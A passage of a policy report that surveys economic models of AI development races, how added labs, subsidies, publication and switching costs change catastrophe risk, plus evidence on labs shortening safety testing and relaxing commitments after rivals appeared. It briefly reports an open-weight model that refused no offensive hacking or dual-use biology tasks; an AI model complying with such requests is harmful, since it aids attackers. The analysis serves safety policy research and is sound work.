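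A cautious public project, which UChicago Harris describes as one that puts safety ahead of speed, is the exception to the general result. Suppose three private labs are equally likely to win and each would bring a 10% risk of doom if it won. Adding a public lab that is just as likely to win but would bring a 2% risk lowers the average risk to 8%. The private labs may also slow down. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can credibly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should too.

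The case for the public lab is weaker if the lab is cautious, since a slow lab will rarely win. The case also depends on a commitment that a government might find hard to keep under pressure to beat a foreign rival. And it assumes that only the winner's safety matters. If every lab that trains dangerous systems can cause a disaster, a careful fourth lab still adds some risk.

### How much delay a lab will accept

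In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much safety a month's delay must add before a lab will accept it. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, because safety research continues in the meantime.

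Gan's hurdle is the reduction in danger that makes a lab willing to wait one more month. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly chances of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period. Four quantities determine the hurdle:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later.
- k is the contest sensitivity, or how strongly an earlier finish raises a lab's odds of winning.
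- s is the prize's share of all the value at stake in the industry. The rest is what the labs are worth whether or not they win.

A lab that finishes a month earlier gains r because its payoff comes sooner. Its chance of winning, which is 1/N when the labs are level, also rises by k × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). This extra chance is worth k(N − 1)s/N as a fraction of the lab's total expected payoff, so the lab's total gain from the month is r + k(N − 1)s/N.

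On the other side is the danger. Gan assumes that each lab's work accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so if a month's delay by everyone would save an amount V, a single lab's delay saves only V/N. The lab is indifferent when V/N equals its gain from the month. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V = Nr + k(N − 1)s

If the labs chose a common pace together, none could take the prize from another and they would count the whole hazard, so their hurdle would be r alone. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month and k at 0.075, and makes the prize worth three times as much as a lab that survives without winning it. That makes s equal to 3/(N + 3), or 0.6 for two labs, 0.5 for three and 0.43 for four. For three racing labs, the hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle they would set together.

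| Labs | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe | Hurdle if each lab's hazard is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 8.0 |

With a common rule, by contrast, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

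These risks depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Gan took the 75% for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose k to match his assumption that three labs would spend half of their computing power on capability. He also fixed every lab's safety effort at 5% of its computing power, which is why four labs can spend no more than 95% on capability. In surveys, AI researchers give much lower probabilities of catastrophe, with medians of 5% to 10%. When Gan starts from 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. When he starts below about 12%, no value of k makes the labs race at the pace he assumed.

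Even whether a newcomer makes the other labs more or less careful depends on an assumption about hazard. In the main version, four labs working at a given pace create the same total hazard as three, so a newcomer reduces each lab's share of responsibility without adding danger. Gan also works out a version in which each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard, equal to a third of the three-lab total. The last column of the table applies his formula for that case. The hurdle peaks at three labs and then declines slightly, so a fourth lab may make the others a little more careful. Total risk still rises from one lab to five in Gan's calculations, because each newcomer adds hazard. He presents this as a numerical result and doesn't claim that it always holds.

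Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues about restraint by a single lab. If one of his three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Whether rivals slow down depends on how many there are. With Gan's prize, if one lab slows down slightly, a lone rival does too, but rivals in a market of four speed up if they have spare computing power.

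### Whether rivals can stop together

In all these models, each firm chooses once and sticks to its choice. Real developers watch each other and can change course, so they might be able to stop before the danger becomes too great.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced technology, and it ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it wrongly believed that its rival's technology would stay at its current level. At that upper limit, even a firm with this belief would find the next step too dangerous, and a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

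Fudenberg and Koh argue in a footnote that the same reasoning extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it stop, and so on down to the last. If this argument is right, entry alone would not push the technology past the limit.

But the chain holds only if every firm is visible and rational. When news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. The same happens when a firm thinks its rival is too likely to keep racing whatever the danger. The analysis of these cases covers only two firms, but more firms would presumably make them worse. If a developer is 95% sure that any given rival would stop, it is 86% sure that three rivals would all stop and 77% sure that five would, assuming their decisions are independent. It is also harder to be sure that a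 newcomer without a track record would stop.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models firms that can pause and restart. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capability runs ahead of it. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Keeping pace then lowers annual growth by 10 percentage points, so the two firms are better off keeping pace together if racing brings a yearly risk of disaster above 10%.

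Each firm is still tempted to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. When the risk is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate risks, either can happen. Keeping pace is harder when firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Both papers model only two firms, so we can learn more from them about what stops a race than about how entry affects it.

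### Why the answers differ

The simplest difference is where the newcomer's resources come from. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues divide a fixed total, so their newcomer takes resources from firms that would have spent more of them on safety. Gan's newcomer brings its own computing power, and the other labs keep theirs. xAI is closer to Gan's assumption, because its data centres added to the computing power available for frontier research. A startup that rents chips another developer would otherwise have used is closer to the fixed total. The supply of advanced chips can't grow much in a few months, so a sudden wave of entry would probably be closer to the fixed total at first.

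The effect of another lab on the risk of disaster also depends on whether the labs share one risk or can each cause a separate accident. Suppose that each lab has a 10% chance of going too far. If the danger is a hidden property of the technology, as in Polborn's model, and all the labs go equally far, then either all of them go too far or none does. The risk is 10% whether there are three labs or four. If each lab can have its own independent accident, the risk is 27% with three labs and 34% with four.

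Polborn and Gan differ almost entirely in how much of the hazard each lab answers for. Let p in Polborn's formula be the ratio of the prize to a surviving lab's value without it, which is 3 in Gan's example. The contest part of Gan's hurdle, k(N − 1)s, then equals k × N × Polborn's pressure. Gan's main version has the extra N because each lab answers for only 1/N of the hazard, whereas in Polborn's model any firm that goes further than the rest raises the danger for the whole industry. When Gan fixes the hazard per lab, the N becomes a constant 3, and his hurdle peaks at three labs, as Polborn's pressure does when p is 3.

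The model that fits depends on the kind of accident. A flaw in a training method that every developer uses would act like Polborn's hidden limit, so a fourth lab that used the method no more aggressively than the others would add little risk. Thefts of model parameters and containment failures during testing happen to individual labs, so the risk grows with the number of labs. Most of the accidents that regulators can point to are of this kind, so extra frontier labs probably add risk even if each lab is no less careful than before.

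The risk of catastrophe depends at least as much on how far being first decides the prize as on the number of firms. In one of Polborn's examples, the prize is worth only a tenth of the loss. With two firms, his formula gives a 7% risk of catastrophe at a contest exponent of 3 and 42% at an exponent of 30, when a slight edge nearly settles the contest. Going from two firms to ten at the higher exponent lowers the risk only to 21%. In Gan's model with three labs, making the contest half as decisive cuts the risk from 75% to 49%, and removing its decisiveness entirely cuts the risk to 12%. Publishing every finding immediately would also remove that decisiveness, because no lab could get ahead.

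In a similar example in the earlier draft of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh vary how much a lead is worth. When the two firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they take the technology to at most 1.0 on the model's scale. This limit rises to 3.5 and then 4.7 as a lead becomes more valuable.

The prize for being first with an ordinary AI product looks modest, since rivals match a new model within months. Developers who expect AGI to bring lasting dominance may still behave as if the winner takes everything, because developers in race models act on their beliefs about the prize. If those beliefs are wrong, showing developers that they are wrong would help safety.

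### Newcomers that start behind

Most of these calculations treat the new firm as equal to the established ones, although a startup usually begins well behind them. If only the most advanced technology creates danger, as in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a follower can race to catch up without adding risk until it reaches the front. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower does this even when the two firms would keep pace with each other once they were level.

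A follower can still make the leader less careful. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model with public capabilities, a leader that is 0.4 ahead of the runner-up, with enmity at 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.8. If a newcomer arrives only 0.1 behind, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. A newcomer that arrives behind the existing runner-up has no effect, because the leader responds only to its closest rival.

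Models with identical firms can't address how careful the follower itself will be. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led to unsafe choices, though the race was short and much simpler than a real one. If startups respond in the same way, the danger from a newcomer may be greatest while it is close enough to the leaders to think that cutting corners would close the gap.

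## Why it matters which barrier is lowered

Race models usually add a firm without specifying how it entered the market. Governments can't simply add a firm, but they can make chips cheaper or make it easier for customers to change supplier. These two measures affect a race differently.

Computing power and capital are barriers to starting. A firm that can't pay for a training run never joins the race, so lowering these barriers adds competitors. Switching costs and user data protect firms that already have a product. A business that has built its software around one company's model is reluctant to rewrite it, and the developer learns from how the business uses the model. These advantages reward firms for being early, so lowering these barriers reduces the incentive to rush.

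Gan's hurdle, the monthly reduction in danger needed to make a lab willing to wait another month, gives a rough idea of the two effects. It is 8.3% with three labs and 10.6% with four. If arriving early counted half as much toward winning the prize, for example because customers switched easily to later models, the hurdle would be 4.5% for three labs and 5.8% for four. Four labs with mobile customers would then race less hard than three labs with captive ones. However, this version of the hurdle leaves out any accidents the fourth lab might have.

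### Releasing too early

Choi and colleagues model the reward for releasing an AI product early. Two firms have each developed a product and can release it now or wait one period. The products have the same probability of being unsafe, and the risks may be correlated because the firms use similar methods. A safe product earns a profit of 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe, after which its developer pays a fixed liability and withdraws it. A firm that waits can test its product before release. The test always passes a safe product but may also pass an unsafe one. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

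Suppose the liability is 1, each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the products are either both safe or both unsafe, and testing catches every fault. If both firms wait, they release only safe products and share the market, so each expects to earn 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.225. If both release now, each expects to lose 0.05 in the first period and earn 0.225 in the second, for a total of 0.175. Both do better if both wait, but whether they wait depends on how much of the market a first mover keeps.

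| First mover's later share | Profit from releasing alone | Profit from waiting while the rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.170 | 0.180 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.215 | 0.135 | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | 0.260 | 0.090 | Both release |

At 80%, a firm does better by releasing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 0.260 rather than 0.225 if the rival waits, and 0.175 rather than 0.090 if the rival releases. This is a race to the bottom, since both firms release and end up with less than if both had waited. At 70%, the result depends on fear of missing out. A firm does best to wait if it expects its rival to wait, and to release if it expects its rival to release, even though it has learned nothing new about its product. Choi and colleagues find that counting these cases greatly widens the conditions under which a race can happen.

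A rule that makes switching easier could move a market from the bottom row to the top row without making either firm more cautious. In the middle row, a believable promise to wait might be enough.

Similar technology makes a race more likely, because a head start only helps if the rival's product also turns out to be safe and competes with it. If the two risks in the example were independent, the chance that both products were safe would fall from 45% to 20%. Even a first mover with an 80% share would then be in the same position as in the middle row. Newcomers that distill a leader's model, or build on the same open-weight model, probably make a race more likely because they make the risks more alike.

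### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

The opposite can happen when tests are unreliable. Suppose a product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, the test misses a quarter of unsafe products, and a first mover keeps 60% of the market. If both firms release now, each expects a payoff of 0.10. If both wait, each expects 0.07, because the test may miss an unsafe product. But a firm that waits while its rival releases expects 0.16, because it learns at the rival's expense whether the technology is safe. The firm that releases alone expects only 0.04. So both wait, and each expects less than if both had released.

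Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only when judged by the firms' joint profits. In this example, society is better off if both firms wait whenever the harm from an unsafe product exceeds about 1.2 times the per-period value of a safe one to its developer and customers combined. A large catastrophe would do more harm than that, so everyone else should want the firms to wait, even though it hurts them.

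As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the typical failure changes from a race to the bottom to excessive waiting. With a liability of 1 and both periods counting equally, firms can have a joint interest in waiting once that chance passes 50%. Just above 50%, a race to the bottom is typical. Excessive waiting becomes typical at about 55% if a first mover keeps 60% of the market, and at about 62% if it keeps 80%. Above 73%, neither firm releases early, which is also best for them jointly. These percentages are high because the liability is small. If a catastrophe cost a firm nine times its profit, the joint interest in waiting could begin at 10%.

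Choi and colleagues would therefore start by setting the right liability. They divide the total harm by the value of a safe product to society, with that value expressed as a multiple of the firm's profit. If a catastrophe did harm worth 30 times a period's profit, and customers gained twice as much as the firm earned, the product would be worth 3 times the profit to society, so the liability should be 30/3, or 10 times the profit. A startup might go bankrupt long before paying that much, which weakens the deterrent for the firms that lower barriers would bring in. Even under a perfect liability rule, each firm would still want to beat the other, so Choi and colleagues also recommend reducing first-mover advantages. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they think direct regulation may be necessary.

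The model has two firms throughout, so it can't show whether easier switching would attract a third. The firms choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety.

### How much coming first is worth

People who chat with AI systems seem easy to win over. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users used at least two assistants, though the sample was unusually comfortable with technology. Businesses that build on a model are probably harder to win over. *State of AI* (2026) examines usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Most users of a new model soon left it, but users tended to stay if it was the first model to solve an important problem for them, because they had built their systems around it.

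Even on OpenRouter, a marketplace where switching models is easy, closed models handled about 80% of the traffic in mid-2025, although open-weight models performed about 90% as well at a fraction of the price. By July 2026 closed models from the four leading American labs had only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two figures don't cover exactly the same models, and OpenRouter's customers are the ones most willing to switch. Still, an early lead in sales can evidently disappear in about a year when the alternatives are cheap enough.

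Choi and colleagues list another advantage that easier switching wouldn't reduce. A lab with the best internal model can use it to write code and run experiments, and so build the next model faster. If labs are racing for this advantage, helping customers leave will slow them only a little, and sharing research findings would slow them more.

### Publishing every finding at once

Gan works out what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from one shared frontier, so no lab could get ahead by moving faster.

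Publication would also make each lab take the whole danger into account. When three labs work separately, a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds. If the labs share their findings, its extra work brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much and adds a third of the danger. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the lab makes the choice that the three would make together.

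Under full publication, Gan's hurdle falls from 8.3% a month to 0.25%, the same level as under a common rule. The number of labs drops out of the formula, so a fourth lab would not change the pace of the race. This is not true of any other measure discussed here.

Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of this:

- Delay gives the publishing lab a head start. With Gan's numbers, a lab four months ahead of two level rivals has a 40% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all were level.
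- Labs can keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Publishing only to domestic labs would require some way of keeping the findings from everyone else.

A lab that published when others didn't would also give away its lead, so the result depends on a rule that binds all labs. Gan presents this rule as a benchmark and doesn't claim that it would be self-enforcing.

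Today's open-weight models are much weaker than this benchmark. They are finished products that arrive about four months after comparable closed ones, according to Epoch AI, and the leading labs keep many of their methods secret. Choi and colleagues nevertheless want governments to support open-weight models, because a cheap alternative reduces what a leader can gain by going first. That seems right, but if many firms build on the same few open models, their risks become more alike, and in Choi and colleagues' own model this makes a race more likely. They hope that giving academic researchers more computing power and data would encourage a wider variety of approaches.

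### What open weights cost in misuse

Neither model includes deliberate misuse. Gan's catastrophe is a loss of control, and Choi and colleagues assume that a developer can withdraw a dangerous product. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, which changes when a firm would release one. With a liability of 1, a lone firm that couldn't test its product would release it if the chance of its being unsafe were below two thirds, because it could withdraw the product after the first harm. If it couldn't, the limit would be one half. An open-weight developer may not keep even to that limit, since it is unlikely to pay for what strangers do with its model.

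The open models are also getting closer to the frontier in dangerous skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that defenders therefore have less time to prepare. In a separate test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

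*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But this protection weakens as chips get cheaper. At the current rate, the cost of running a given model falls by about a third a year, and the model remains available.

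### Cheaper computing power

A discount on computing power can help safety or harm it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled two firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The firm with better performance is more likely to win the race, and a disaster hurts both. Each firm's performance and safety follow two formulas:

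performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

Here α and β measure how much safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as the system gets more capable. A and B are constants.

Suppose cheaper chips lead a firm to double both kinds of spending. Performance rises by a factor of 2^β, and the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1 (a 90% chance of avoiding disaster), they rise to 10.7 to 1 (91.5%) when θ is 0.5 and fall to 7.6 to 1 (88.3%) when θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many settings and found that, for identical firms, cheaper computing power lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller.

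So the case for a general subsidy depends on θ, and nobody has a good estimate of it for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite some tests in which harmlessness improved with model size about as much as helpfulness did, which is mildly encouraging. But those tests used chatbots from 2022, and controlling a more capable system might be much harder. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the effect of extra resources on risk depends instead on the number of firms.

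Governments can also subsidise one firm. If one firm gets twice as much performance from the same computing power, and θ is fairly high, halving the price of computing power for the weaker firm is worse for safety than halving it for the stronger one, because the weaker firm catches up and the closer race leads both to cut corners. When θ is higher still, the safest subsidy in their example is none at all. This weakens the case for giving startups cheap chips so that they can challenge the leaders, since a new lab will usually be less efficient. When θ is low and each firm can cause its own disaster, subsidising the weaker firm is safer, because a firm that has fallen far behind is the one tempted to skimp on safety.

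Subsidising the more careful firm does not always reduce risk. Jensen and colleagues call a firm safety-conscious if it thinks safety is hard to achieve. When only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising such a firm is better than subsidising its rival if the rival is far more complacent. If the two differ only a little, the subsidy often does harm, because the rival cuts its safety work to keep up. If the more careful firm is instead the one that fears a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the less careful firm, which spends more on safety when the race becomes easier for it.

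In this model, a subsidy large enough to put every rival out of contention can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the subsidised firm no longer has to hurry. It would in effect create a monopoly, and it works only if the firm doesn't value faster progress for its own sake.

Jensen and colleagues hold the number of firms fixed. A real subsidy might bring in new firms, although public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI would probably help fast followers more than new frontier labs.

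### Computing power for safety work

A subsidy that pays only for safety research avoids most of this uncertainty. In the example above, doubling only the computing power used for safety raises the odds from 9:1 to 12.7:1, or 92.7%, whatever θ is, because performance doesn't change.

A firm can offset a safety subsidy by rearranging its own budget. If a lab already uses 5,000 chips for safety and receives 5,000 more on condition that it uses them for safety, it can move its own 5,000 to capability research. It then does the same amount of safety work as before and races faster. Jensen and colleagues leave to future work the study of contracts that trade a discount for a safety commitment, but such a contract would need to cover the lab's total safety spending as well as the donated chips.

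Even a genuine increase in safety work gives labs some reason to speed up, because it makes haste less dangerous. In Gan's model, this speed-up offsets part of the reduction in risk. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept their pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk to 54%, but labs also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%.

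The gain is larger if the labs can't speed up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers one regulated lab that moves computing power from customers to safety without changing when any advance in capability arrives. Diverting 11.5% of the value of customer services to safety, with a larger share of computing power going to safety early on, lowers the risk from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Starting early helps because what researchers learn protects against all later danger.

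A regulator would still have to recognise safety research. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or serving one, but it is harder to tell whether the training is for safety, and good safety research can also make models more capable. One solution would be to give the computing power to independent testers and safety startups that don't build frontier models. They would not be competing to build the most capable model, but they would still need developers to give them access to their models.

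### Predicted effects of lowering each barrier

The table shows what the theoretical models and the tests in this section and the previous one imply. A dagger (†) marks an entry that rests on theory alone. Tests of real AI models support the only entry without a dagger, but they measured what the models can do, not how much harm they have caused.

| Barrier lowered | Speed | Safety effort | Misuse |
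|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' switching costs | Slower, unless easier sales attract new frontier labs† | More testing before release† | No clear prediction |
| Leaders' exclusive user data | Slower, with the same exception† | More testing before release† | No clear prediction |
| Secrecy of research, if all labs publish at once | Much slower† | Each lab counts the whole danger† | Higher, if attackers can use the findings† |
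| Access to models, through open weights | Slower if leaders gain less from being first† | Either way, since leads shrink but risks become more alike† | Higher, because capable models are close behind the frontier and at least one refused no dangerous task |
| Price of computing power, for every lab | Faster† | Higher if θ is below α/β, lower if it is above† | Higher if more labs release open weights† |
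| Price of computing power, for a weaker lab | Faster† | Lower if θ is high, sometimes higher if it is low† | Higher if that lab releases open weights† |
| Computing power for safety work only | Slightly faster if labs can respond† | Higher, if labs don't cut their own spending† | Lower if the work improves safeguards† |
| Capital for new frontier labs | Usually faster† | Usually lower† | Higher if the new labs release open weights† |

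## How AI developers have behaved when new rivals appeared

Many experts share the worry behind the race models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics", meaning developers or states rushing out unsafe systems to get ahead, tied for the most severe. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nothing changed. With practical safeguards in place, their estimate for competitive dynamics was no longer above 10%, but their estimate for concentration of power still was. The experts seem to think racing is easier to control than concentrated power.

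Those are opinions about the future. The evidence on behaviour consists of one laboratory experiment and the record of a few companies.

### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paid people recruited online to play the part of rival technology companies. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it a step and a half. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each time, so it was expected to last nine rounds. Players earned game money worth two pence a unit:

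| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

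Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. People who chose riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of whether someone chose Unsafe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose it, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 70% of the time.

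The effect of falling behind, which gave the experiment its title, is less certain. The researchers looked for it only after their planned tests had failed. It was statistically significant in one of the four models that included a player's position. In that model, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern may have reversed, with players who were ahead taking more risks.

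The size of the prize may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins, which raises expected earnings at every level of risk. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so this player expects about 99 units.

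The experiment suggests that people react to what they see a rival do, and that they copy care as well as recklessness. It can't show the effect of a new entrant, because every player had exactly one rival throughout. A setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas in race models much of the harm falls on others. The players were competing for a few pounds, with no regulator or customers to answer to and no long-term reputation to lose.

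### After ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Google was an early example of an established company reacting to a new rival. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in January 2023 the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google also planned a "Green Lane" to speed up its reviews of new products. The company itself linked a change in its safety process to faster releases, although we can't tell from an internal plan how reviewers actually behaved.

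On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before answering. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the new competitor "invigorating" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

The release dates only partly match that promise. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but Altman had already announced that approximate timing in December. He had also said that the full o3 model would follow shortly, and it didn't come out until April. Deep Research, a tool built on a version of o3, did appear quickly, on 2 February, but OpenAI didn't publish its safety report until 25 February, after paying customers had been using the tool for three weeks. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a model card, the document that describes a model's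 tests and limits.

The evidence that testing time shrank is stronger. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had given testers days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some of these people blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it published the same month, describes building such tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements. But testing time had begun to shrink before R1's release. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week.

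DeepSeek probably had more effect on OpenAI's policy on open weights. On 31 January Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". In July OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language models since 2019 to run more safety tests, and it released them in August. It also deliberately trained a version to be dangerous, to find out what an attacker could do with the weights. The new rival therefore probably pushed OpenAI towards a riskier kind of release, but OpenAI did extra testing first.

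Much of the other reaction to DeepSeek's R1 was commentary. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and others predicted a reckless race, but neither claim is evidence of what any lab did differently. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, citing global competition for leadership in AI. It didn't name DeepSeek, and it might have dropped the promise anyway.

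We also can't compare the leading labs with a similar lab that had no new rival, because they all learned about R1 at the same time. President Trump took office the day DeepSeek released R1, and that same day he revoked the order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. A lab that cut its testing that spring might have been reacting to either event or continuing an earlier trend.

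### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, and OpenAI says it won't deploy a model at the "High" level until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In April 2025 it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

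OpenAI set four conditions for doing so. It would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Because OpenAI committed to announcing any adjustment, outsiders could at least see when it used the clause.

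The third condition is weaker than it looks when there are many developers. Suppose a careless newcomer releases a model that raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 3%. An established lab might calculate that loosening its own safeguards would add only 0.2 percentage points, and decide that this isn't meaningful. If five labs reason the same way, together they add one percentage point.

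Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it had to. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

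Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is close to Polborn's race model, in which cautious firms loosen their restrictions to match the least cautious one. But Anthropic also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its rules because of rivals it expected to face, though no newcomer had yet forced it to.

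Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than rivalry. It said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the US government had been slow to act on safety. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model parameters was "currently not possible".

The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, in October 2024, three months before R1, so DeepSeek's success can't have been the cause. Williams and Freund describe the 2026 change as a new starting point, in which Anthropic begins with weaker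 safeguards that it promises to raise in certain cases, rather than strong ones that it could lower.

Two of these cases concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary.

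Each additional frontier developer makes both of Anthropic's promises less likely to apply. The more rivals there are, the harder it is to be sure that none is close behind, and a single rival without a strong safety argument releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Even a careful newcomer can have this effect if it is secretive, because Anthropic needs evidence of its safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment.

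A third promise could have the opposite effect. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. A careful newcomer could then improve safety at an established lab, though Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

### Slowing down among close rivals

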